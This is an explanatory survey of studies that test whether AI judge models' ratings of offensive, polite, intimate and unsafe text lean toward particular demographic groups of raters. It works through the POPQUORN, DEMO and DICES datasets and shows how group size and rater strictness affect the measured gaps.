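Raters are harder to weight when a developer wants them to match the population on age, sex, education and region at once. The developer can borrow a method from sortition, the practice of choosing citizens' panels by lot. A lottery draws many possible panels that meet quotas for every trait, and each rater's weight is their chance of being on any one panel. Raters with a rare combination of traits appear on most panels, so they count for more.

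Reweighting gives each group its proper share of influence, but the reward model still favours the answer the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of younger raters prefer answer A and 60% of older raters prefer answer B. In the unbalanced workforce, 58% of labels favour A, and a reward model learns to score it about 0.32 points higher than B. Reweighting lowers these figures to 53% and 0.12 points, but training still pushes the chatbot toward A, which most older people like less.

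Reweighting also requires labels from particular people, which a judge model doesn't provide. A developer would therefore have to measure the judge's agreement with each group before trying to correct for differences between groups.

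## Whose ratings of offensive, polite and intimate text models reproduce

Researchers can test which groups a judge model already agrees with by asking it, without naming any group, to rate texts that people of known backgrounds have rated. Studies that did this with Reddit comments, emails and tweets mostly found that models' ratings are closer to White raters' than to Black raters'. But the gap is small, and some of it arises because the datasets contain so few Black raters.

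### POPQUORN and DEMO

Most of these studies use POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* It contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 people, whom they recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive they found Reddit comments, from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). The 1,500 comments include many borderline cases, where Pei and Jurgens expected raters' backgrounds to matter most. In another task, 506 people rated how polite an email would seem if a colleague had sent it. The 3,718 emails come from the archive of the energy company Enron, and other participants had rewritten more than half of them to sound more polite. Each person rated about 50 texts.

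Raters often disagreed, with an alpha of 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness. After adjusting for age, gender and education, Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters scored the same comment 0.29 points more offensive than White raters, and the same email 0.13 points more polite. College graduates scored emails about 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school diploma. Men and women did not differ significantly on offensiveness and differed by only 0.04 points on politeness.

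The DEMO dataset, from *Beyond Demographics* (2025), combines these two sets of ratings with three others and records each rater's gender, age, race and education in a common format. The paper tested how well models can learn to predict individuals' ratings. Training a model on raters' demographic details did not significantly improve its predictions, but training it on each person's own ratings did. As with preferences between AI answers, most of the variation is between individuals.

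Occhipinti and colleagues used three of DEMO's five tasks:

| Task | Texts | Ratings | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,992 | 11,355 | 237 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 12,489 | 251 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 23,896 | 483 |
| Total | 7,210 | 47,740 | 971 |

Occhipinti and colleagues report 43,402 ratings in total, but their figures for the three tasks add up to 47,740. They left out chatbot safety, which has a different scale, and sentiment, for which all the raters were over 50. They also left out groups with very few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people.

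### Earth mover's distance

Occhipinti and colleagues gave each model a text and the question people had answered about it. They then compared the probability the model assigned to each of the five possible ratings with the share of raters in a group who had chosen that rating.

Their measure, earth mover's distance (EMD), treats the two distributions as piles of earth along the scale. It is the amount of earth that has to move to turn one pile into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. On a scale with $K$ points,

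$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| P_k - Q_k \right|$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that the model gives a rating of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's raters who did. The largest possible distance is $K-1$, when everyone in the group chooses one end of the scale and the model chooses the other. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity score, $s = 1 - \text{EMD}/(K-1)$, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the measure described earlier for reward models. Occhipinti and colleagues took it from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), who had applied it to opinion surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*

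In the example mentioned earlier, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. Llama 70B's probabilities average about 3.5, so a comparison of averages would put the model equally far from both groups. The cumulative shares show a difference:

| | Men | Women | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rated 2 or lower | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
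| Rated 3 or lower | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Rated 4 or lower | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The distance between the model and the men is 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, which gives a score of 0.76. For the women it is 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45, which gives 0.64. The model is closer to the men because it gave almost no weight to either end of the scale, where three of the four women's ratings lie.

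### Results for 23 models

The 23 models had from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests, as chatbots do.

All the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones gave ratings closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. The average gap in similarity between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, or about 0.36 and 0.19 points on the rating scale. Among instruction-tuned models, the gap was smallest for offensiveness, at 0.023, and three of the twelve were no closer to White raters than to Black raters on that task.

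With all three tasks combined, every model's ratings were closest to those of college graduates. All twelve instruction-tuned models were also closest to college graduates on politeness, but nine of them were closest to people with a high school education or less on offensiveness. Men and women differed by less than 0.01 on average. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest, although the closest age group changed from task to task. Occhipinti and colleagues take this as an early sign that instruction-tuning changes whose ratings a model matches.

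### When a group has few raters

A group's score also depends on how many of its members rated each text. Suppose a group's members are evenly split between ratings of 2 and 3, and a model predicts exactly that split. If only one member rates the text, the observed distribution is all 2 or all 3, and the model scores 0.875. If six members rate it, the observed split is usually closer to even, and the model scores 0.96 on average. The model therefore scores 0.086 higher with six raters than with one, a difference almost as large as the gap found for base models.

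The problem disappears if a model puts all its probability on one rating. A model that always predicts 2 would average 0.875 for this group, however many members rate the text. Instruction-tuned models concentrate their probability on one or two ratings, so uneven group sizes affect them less than they affect base models.

Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeating the comparison 20 times. The gaps for base models shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The racial gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but all of these models remained closer to White raters. The researchers therefore trust the order of the groups for instruction-tuned models but not the size of the gaps.

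In another check, they counted how often a model's most probable rating was also the group's most common one. The racial gaps for instruction-tuned models mostly grew. This check prevents a model from scoring well by spreading its probability widely, but it doesn't correct for group size. If 60% of a group would choose 2 and the rest 3, a model that chooses 2 matches a single rater 60% of the time, but matches the most common rating of six raters 82% of the time, counting ties as matches. The larger gaps may therefore come partly from the larger number of White raters.

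### The same texts with other models

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on POPQUORN in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. They measured how far each model's rating was from a group's average rating of the same text. All nine models' politeness ratings were further from those of Black and Asian raters than from those of White raters. The differences for Black raters ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 points.

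GPT-4's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points further from those of both Black and Asian raters than from those of White raters. Six of the nine models were significantly further from Black raters than from White raters, two showed no significant difference, and one small model, Tulu2-7B, was closer to Black raters. The paper's conclusion that all nine models are closer to White raters on both tasks is therefore too strong. Five models were closer to women than to men on politeness, by at most 0.07 points.

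Few raters can widen these gaps too. Every comment had a rating from a White person, but only 1,003 of the 1,500 had one from a Black person, and 708 from an Asian person. Where a group had rated a comment at all, its average came from roughly 6.6 White, 1.6 Black or 1.4 Asian raters. With so few people, the averages vary a lot by chance. If $\sigma_m$ is the typical gap between the model's rating and a group's true average, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of individual ratings of the same comment, and $n$ is the number of raters, the typical gap from the observed average is

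$$\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}}$$

The published figures imply that $\sigma_r$ is about 1.05. If $\sigma_m$ were 0.8 for every group, the typical gap would be 0.90 for White raters and 1.15 for Black raters. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is about 80% of the typical gap, so it would differ by about 0.20 points between the two groups. An even-handed judge could therefore produce nearly all of GPT-4's gap between these groups on offensiveness.

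Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* by comparing GPT-4o and Claude with individual ratings, three chosen at random for each text. They also adjusted for differences between raters and between texts. The models were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black raters than from White raters on offensiveness, and 0.14 to 0.15 points further on politeness. Asian raters did not differ significantly from White raters on either task, which suggests that small numbers caused much of the Asian gap that Sun and colleagues found.

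Schäfer and colleagues found that a rater's gender had no significant effect on the distance between the models' ratings and the rater's. On offensiveness, that distance grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age, or 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. On politeness, the models were at least 0.34 points closer to people with a high school diploma or more education than to people without one. But people without a diploma supplied only 76 ratings, and there were probably only a few of them. Together, demographic details explained little of the difference between the models and the raters.

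These studies don't independently confirm each other, because they all use POPQUORN's ratings. Only about 33 of the people who rated its comments for offensiveness were Black. If those raters happened to be unusual, every study would find a similar gap.

### Strict judges and generous raters

A model's ratings can also be further from a group's because they are lower or higher overall. Occhipinti and colleagues' models gave emails an average politeness rating of about 2.5, compared with 3.3 from people. If a model rates every email lower than people do, it will be furthest from the group with the highest ratings, even if it ranks the emails in the same order as that group.

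This could explain most of the politeness results. Black raters rated emails 0.13 points higher than White raters did, and GPT-4o and Claude were further from Black raters than from White raters by a similar amount, 0.14 to 0.15 points. College graduates gave lower ratings than people with only a high school diploma, and both models were about 0.1 points closer to the graduates. Asian raters gave the lowest ratings of the three racial groups, and half of the instruction-tuned models in the larger study were closest to them. Schäfer and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o and Claude also rated emails too low, so the explanation is only plausible for those two models.

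On offensiveness, a strict judge should be closer to Black raters, who gave the highest ratings. That may be one reason the gap among instruction-tuned models was smallest on this task. A difference in strictness is also a less likely explanation for any remaining gap. However, Black raters' scores varied more, and variation within a group can itself lower agreement.

Differences in strictness matter when a rating triggers an action, such as deleting every comment that scores 4 or more. They matter less for preference labels, because a constant shift in ratings does not change which of two answers scores higher.

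### Judgments about what is reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) found that models' answers leaned toward those of White and more educated people on questions outside these datasets. The study asked 26 models for legally reasonable amounts in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. It also presented the situations to 500 people, asking about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount.

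The researchers rescaled the answers to each question so that all 25 counted about equally, then compared each family of models with each group using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(m, h) = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Here $m_i$ and $h_i$ are the models' and the group's typical answers to question $i$. The similarity is 1 if one set of answers is a constant multiple of the other. Every model family was closer to White people than to others, to men than to women, to people aged 45 and over than to younger people, and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those without one.

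Patel and colleagues call the differences modest and found few clear leans on individual questions. The combined differences were statistically significant, but the test relied on thousands of artificial sets of answers drawn from the real ones. Drawing more sets can make even a tiny difference significant without adding new people, so the test can't show that another sample of people would give the same result.

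On some questions, the models' answers were far from those of people in general. The models' median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days, while the human median was 10. A gap that large probably matters more than whether the models' answers were slightly closer to men's or women's.

### Five datasets, one consistent gap

Alipour and colleagues tested whether these leans hold in other datasets. Their five sources of offensive or hateful text include POPQUORN and NLPositionality, whose raters were volunteers from more than 80 countries. They correlated each model's ratings with each group's average ratings. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

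| Dataset | Men | Women | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

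The correlation was higher for White raters than for Black raters in all five datasets. Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small open model, Solar, showed the same pattern. No other difference between groups was consistent. Correlations were higher for women in four datasets and for men in the fifth. Correlations for Asian raters were about the same as for White raters in NLPositionality but much lower in POPQUORN.

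Correlation ignores overall strictness, so strict judges can't explain these gaps. The number of raters can, because averages over more people are steadier. If a model's correlation with a single rater is $r_1$, and two raters' scores correlate $\rho$ with each other, its correlation with the average of $n$ raters is

$$r_n = r_1 \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.29, close to POPQUORN's alpha, averaging ratings multiplies a model's correlation with individual raters by 1.59 for 6.6 White raters, 1.17 for 1.6 Black raters and 1.12 for 1.4 Asian raters. A model that correlated equally well with individuals from every group, and 0.67 with the White average, would correlate about 0.49 with the Black average and 0.47 with the Asian average. The actual correlations were 0.42 and 0.48. By this rough estimate, group size accounts for the entire gap between White and Asian raters and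 about 0.18 of the 0.25 gap between White and Black raters.

The Reddit comments in POPQUORN already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. Pei and Jurgens found that these scores correlated 0.66 with White raters' average scores but only about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian raters, and inferred that most of the earlier raters were White. However, much of that difference could come from the number of people in each average.

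### What the other factors explain

Alipour and colleagues also counted how often a model's label exactly matched an individual rater's, which avoids the problem with averages. About 60% of labels matched. If the models match White raters 60% of the time, the study's regression implies a rate of about 58% for Black raters and 56% for Asian raters. When the regression includes the additional factors described earlier, such as the difficulty of a text, the rates for Black and Asian raters are both about 57%. The models matched women slightly less often than men in this analysis, although the correlations were mostly higher for women, so the direction of such a small gap can depend on the measure.

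Models matched people less often on difficult texts, meaning those that raters disagreed about more. They matched raters more often when those raters were quicker to take offence than others who rated the same text. Alipour and colleagues suggest that the models tend to label text as offensive, so a group will appear closer to them if it happens to include more sensitive raters or receive more clearly offensive texts. Because projects recruit raters and assign texts differently, the group that models match best could change from dataset to dataset.

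These factors explain far more of the variation in matches than demographic details do, but that does not show that models match all groups equally often. Even if a model matched one group 60% of the time and an equally large group 50% of the time, group membership would have a pseudo-R² of only about 0.007. Difficulty has a much higher pseudo-R² because it reduces agreement with everyone.

Adjusting for sensitivity can also remove part of a real difference between groups. If members of one group find a kind of insult more offensive because of their experience, they count as more sensitive raters, and the adjustment cancels some of that effect. The gap for Black raters nonetheless grew slightly after the adjustment.

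### A study that found no consistent lean

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on POPQUORN's two tasks, on NLPositionality and on a set of Wikipedia comments, with three prompts for each. They counted how often a model's rating exactly matched an individual rater's, and adjusted for the prompt and for disagreement among raters. The models tended to match White raters more often on both POPQUORN tasks, but raters who were not White more often on NLPositionality. The Wikipedia data did not include raters' race.

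The researchers conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They report probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, which appear to come from regression coefficients, with 0.5 meaning no difference. If so, a model that matched one group half the time would match the other at most 55% of the time. That gap of up to 5 points is no smaller than the 2- to 4-point gaps implied by Alipour and colleagues' regression. The two studies share two models and two datasets, and they disagree partly about whether a gap of a few points matters.

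Their groups also differ. Brown and colleagues combined everyone who was not White into one group. In Alipour and colleagues' version of NLPositionality, Black raters supplied about a fifth of the labels from Asian, Black and Hispanic raters. If a model matched Black raters 10 points less often than everyone else, the combined group would show a gap of only 2 points, which slightly higher agreement with Asian raters could reverse. The studies probably sorted the raters differently too, since White people supplied 62% of the labels in one version but made up 28% of the raters in the other.

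The questions also differed on NLPositionality. Raters had judged whether a post was hate speech, but Brown and colleagues asked the models whether it was toxic, which is a broader category. The models may therefore have matched whichever group called more posts hate speech. The result is weak evidence that models are biased toward the judgments of people who are not White, but it does show how easily the direction of the gap between groups can change.

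Removing rater disagreement from the regression hardly changed the results, so differences in difficulty do not seem to hide a large gap between groups in these four datasets.

### How the methods account for the conflict

The choice of comparison explains much of the remaining disagreement:

| Study | What the model's rating is compared with | Do small groups look further away? | Result for race |
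|---|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | a group's distribution of ratings | yes, mainly for base models | closer to White raters, even with equal numbers of ratings for instruction-tuned models |
| Sun and colleagues | a group's average | yes | closer to White raters on politeness, mixed on offensiveness |
| Schäfer and colleagues | individual ratings | no | further from Black raters only |
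| Alipour and colleagues, correlations | a group's average | yes | lower for Black raters in all five datasets |
| Alipour and colleagues, exact matches | individual labels | no | slightly fewer matches with Black and Asian raters |
| Brown and colleagues | individual labels | no | direction depends on the dataset |

The largest gaps in agreement tend to come from comparisons that make small groups look further from the models. The gap between White and Black raters is smaller, but usually remains, when researchers use individual ratings or equal numbers of raters from each group. The evidence that models agree more with White raters than with Asian raters is much weaker, and models don't consistently agree more with one gender.

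A more useful test for preference labels would compare pairs of texts that the same person rated. Someone who rated 50 emails supplies up to 1,225 pairs, or fewer if some ratings are tied. A researcher could count how often a model and that person agree on which email in a pair is more polite, then average the results within each group. Neither a rater's overall strictness nor the number of other people from their group who rated the same email would affect the result. POPQUORN already contains the ratings needed, but with about 33 Black raters for offensiveness and 60 for politeness, the test could detect only a fairly large gap between groups.

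## Chatbot safety ratings tested group by group

In the offensive-text data, one or two people often represented a whole racial group. In DICES-350, a public dataset of chatbot safety ratings, more than 100 raters from a deliberately diverse pool each judged every item. Two teams have used it to compare AI models' verdicts with those of each group. Neither found clear evidence that models agree with some groups more than others, but even this dataset is too small to rule out sizeable differences.

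### 350 conversations and 123 raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses 350 conversations from a larger collection in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into giving unsafe replies. About 22% of the conversations concern race and 14% politics. Experts classed more than 40% as benign.

Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply, answering 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the verdict was "unsure". Just over 60% of verdicts were "safe" and 33% were "unsafe".

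Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups by age and race. They then dropped 19 for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Of the same 123 people, Movva and colleagues dropped 11 and kept 112, and Omar and colleagues kept everyone.

The raters were more lenient than in-house safety experts. On 30% of the conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" but most raters chose "safe". The reverse happened on 4%.

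### How the groups of raters differ

In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With groups this small, a gap that wide would probably occur by chance on a few of the 350 conversations, but the history of racial violence in the US is an obvious explanation here.

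Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with a companion dataset that includes raters in India, for 252 raters in total. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. The researchers estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. But the largest differences were between the three rounds of data collection, which used mostly different raters and, in the last round, different conversations.

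Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured whether members of a group share a view. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the group's members, then a similar measure between members and everyone else, and divided one by the other. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. These are the combinations of race and gender with significant ratios among the 104 raters:

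| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latinx women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so they have no shared view for a judge model to match. After a correction for the number of tests, only White men's ratio of "safe" to "unsafe" ratings and Latinx women's agreement with everyone else remain significant. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own.

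Changing the measure of agreement can reverse the groups' ranking. White raters as a whole had one of the lowest alphas, but Aroyo and colleagues found that these raters were the most likely to choose their own group's most popular verdict. The two results probably differ because white raters chose "safe" so often that alpha discounts much of their agreement as chance.

### GPT-4 and the average rater

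Movva and colleagues had five models, all now old, rate the same 350 conversations from 1 ("completely safe") to 5 ("definitely unsafe"). In one version of the prompt, the model first wrote a one-sentence analysis. The researchers correlated each model's ratings with the share of the 112 raters who had called the reply unsafe. Since people had given yes-or-no verdicts, they also converted the models' ratings into "safe" and "unsafe":

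| Model | Rating only, 1–5 | Rating only, safe or unsafe | Analysis first, 1–5 | Analysis first, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

GPT-4's verdicts correlated 0.59 with the average rating, compared with 0.51 for the median rater, and would have ranked at the 81st percentile of individual raters. The average of three randomly chosen raters reached 0.72. Both human figures are consistent with a correlation of about 0.26 between any two raters' verdicts. On that assumption, GPT-4's verdicts predict the average about as well as one and a half raters would.

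Random error by the raters does not explain the remaining mismatch, because the average ratings from two random halves of the pool correlated at 0.95. GPT-4 called 27 replies safe that most raters called unsafe, and 17 of these gave advice. When a user asked how to treat a cough and the chatbot recommended tea, 63% of raters called the reply unsafe. GPT-4 was stricter than most raters in 21 conversations, 15 of which involved a stereotype or a failure to object to a hateful remark. When a user said White people were the best race, the chatbot replied only that this was a bold statement. GPT-4 called that reply unsafe, but 65% of raters did not.

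Some of this may reflect different instructions rather than different values. Aroyo and colleagues did not publish their full guidelines, and raters told to be wary of advice might well object to the advice about tea.

### The permutation test, step by step

Movva and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with ten groups, formed by combining five racial categories with two genders. Small groups have noisy averages, so some groups will correlate more strongly with GPT-4 than others by luck. To allow for this, the researchers used a permutation test, which for Latinx women works as follows:

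1. Average the Latinx women's verdicts on each conversation, and correlate these averages with GPT-4's ratings.
2. Shuffle the demographic labels among all 112 raters. Each person keeps their own 350 verdicts but may receive someone else's race and gender.
3. Repeat the correlation with the people who now carry the label "Latinx woman". They are a random set of raters, as numerous as the real group.
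4. Do this 5,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 99% of the correlations.
5. Check whether the real group's correlation lies outside that range. If it does, luck in who belongs to the group is an unlikely explanation.

The random groups are the same size as the real one, so a small group doesn't look further from the model merely because its average is noisy. Moving whole people instead of single verdicts also accounts for similarity among each rater's labels. The researchers used 99% ranges because they tested ten groups. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one group falling outside its range by luck would be about 40% with 95% ranges and about 10% with 99% ranges.

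None of the ten groups fell outside its range.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

For Latinx women, the range was 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4's measured correlation with them had to be about 0.10 above or below that of a typical random group for the test to detect a difference. The test would detect a true difference of 0.10 about half the time, and a true difference of 0.05 only about one time in ten.

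A difference of 0.05 is not negligible. In one of the hate-speech datasets described earlier, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.47 with White raters' averages and 0.42 with Black raters'. A study like this one would need roughly seven times as many people in each group, or about 85 Latinx women instead of 12, to detect a gap of that size four times in five. Movva and colleagues also conclude that the dataset is too small to show whether GPT-4 matches some groups better than others, and they found the same problem with Llama and Gemini.

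Agreement with GPT-4 also varied a lot among raters in the same group. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole pool, and within groups it ranged from 0.075 for Latinx women to 0.132 for Asian men. Race and gender are therefore poor predictors of how closely a particular person's verdicts match GPT-4's.

Groups can still differ on average even when variation within them is wide. If the pool consisted of two equal groups whose average correlations with GPT-4 differed by 0.05, the standard deviation within each group would be about 0.104 instead of 0.107, a difference too small to notice in a sample of this size.

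### Predicting which group will object

A judge model could still help a developer if it could flag conversations on which groups disagree. Movva and colleagues told GPT-4 how people had rated the conversations and asked it to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, which of two groups had found a reply less safe. They compared White raters with Black, Asian and Latinx raters in turn. The correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the actual differences were all close to zero.

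Many of the actual differences were small, so the researchers also selected two sets of conversations. In the first, the other group had called each conversation unsafe at least 20 percentage points more often than White raters had. In the second, the two groups differed by less than 3 points. GPT-4's predictions did not differ between the two sets.

These results are weaker evidence against GPT-4 than they seem. If two groups of 25 people had identical views, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 20 points in a given direction on about a dozen of the 350 conversations. The researchers chose the 20-point threshold so that each set would have at least 20 conversations, which suggests that some sets were not much larger. Much of the disagreement GPT-4 failed to predict may therefore have been random noise. A fairer test would first split each group's raters in half and measure how well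 the gap between the groups in one half predicts the gap in the other.

### Swapping one rater in three for a model

Omar and colleagues tested newer models on the same data with the AltRA-Test. As described earlier, it compares alpha among three human raters with alpha after a model's label replaces one of theirs, and allows a small loss. For panels of three, they calculate

$$\text{adjusted gap} = (\alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{human}}) + 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

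Here is an invented example with six conversations, in which the model always replaces rater 3. (The real test replaces a randomly chosen rater on each conversation.)

| Conversation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| 5 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
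| 6 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The three people disagree on conversations 3, 4 and 5, and two of the three pairs of labels differ on each. The observed disagreement is therefore 3 × (2/3) / 6 = 0.333. Seven of the 18 labels are "unsafe", so the expected disagreement, which is the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, is 0.503, and alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.503 = 0.338. When the model replaces rater 3, the panel disagrees on conversations 4, 5 and 6. The observed disagreement is still 0.333, but only six labels are now "unsafe", so the expected disagreement falls to 0.471 and alpha to 0.292.

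The swap lowers alpha by 0.046. This loss is acceptable because it is smaller than the margin of 0.1 × (1 − 0.338) = 0.066, which leaves an adjusted gap of +0.020.

Six conversations are far too few to trust this result, so Omar and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw a new set of conversations from the original ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw three human labels for each conversation, make the swap and recalculate the gap. They repeat this 300 times, and the model passes only if the gap at the fifth percentile is above zero. They recommend using at least 100 items.

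In simulations with 200 items, the test passed 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On photographs with known correct labels, it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Across 20 real datasets, models passed in 95 of 201 cases when Omar and colleagues used each model's best prompt.

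### A model that follows the larger group

When groups of people disagree, no label is correct for everyone. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups, each with its own right answer for every item, and varied their sizes from a nine-to-one split to an even five-to-five split. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it represented the smaller group more accurately than that group's own members did.

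Like a majority vote, a model that always gives the label chosen by the larger group agrees with a random rater more often than two raters agree with each other. Replacing a person with such a model therefore raises agreement, while replacing a person with a model that gives the label chosen by a small minority lowers it.

A model can therefore pass because its labels don't reflect a minority's views. On MultiPref, the dataset of human choices between AI answers, replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. The pooled figures can't show whether Gemini was better than a typical rater at finding the stronger answer or matched majority tastes that other raters don't share.

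Omar and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to fail models that raise agreement by more than the margin as well as those that lower it. This needs much more data. With 300 items, it passed only 52% of simulated models that were exactly as accurate as the raters. The second is to run the ordinary test separately within each group, using only human labels from that group's members.

### Thirteen groups, and one that three models failed

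Four of eleven models passed on the whole DICES-350 pool, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B). Omar and colleagues then tested these four within 13 groups. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, passed in all of them. The other three failed narrowly: Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

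It would be easy to conclude that these models match Latinx raters poorly, but the test was also hardest to pass in that group. Of the three pairs of labels in a mixed panel, one pair is human and two include the model. If the model calls about as many replies unsafe as the group's members do, its adjusted gap is positive only when

$$\alpha_{\text{model}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.15\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

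where $\alpha_{\text{model}}$ is the chance-corrected agreement between the model and individual members. The minimum is different in each group:

| Group | Raters | Alpha among members | Minimum agreement between model and members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 123 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gen Z | 56 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Millennial | 36 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| College degree or higher | 75 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
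| High school or below | 41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Other education | 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Men | 61 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Women | 62 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A model whose agreement with members of every group was 0.12 would meet the minimum in 11 groups and miss it among Black and Latinx raters, although it matched everyone equally well. Among White raters, a model that agreed with people barely more often than chance would meet it. (The real requirement is somewhat higher in each group because of the allowance for sampling error.)

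Carelessness by other raters probably does not explain the high agreement among Latinx raters. The raters whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped as careless came from every racial group except Latinx, and Omar and colleagues included them all again. But Latinx raters also had the highest alpha of the five racial groups in Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis, which left the careless raters out.

Eight of the 13 groups have a human alpha below 0.20, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend, so little can be concluded from a pass in those groups. The Latinx group, whose raters agree with one another most, is one of the few for which the result is informative.

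Running 13 tests also makes a chance failure more likely, even for a model that is a good enough substitute in every group. If such a model had a 95% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all 13 only 51% of the time. The tests overlap because each rater belongs to several groups, but one narrow failure is still unsurprising. All three models failed in the same group, but those failures are not independent evidence because the models were tested against the same 22 people and the same high bar.

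Small changes to the method can also reverse close results. When Omar and colleagues used panels of ten instead of three on the whole pool, three more models passed on DICES-350.

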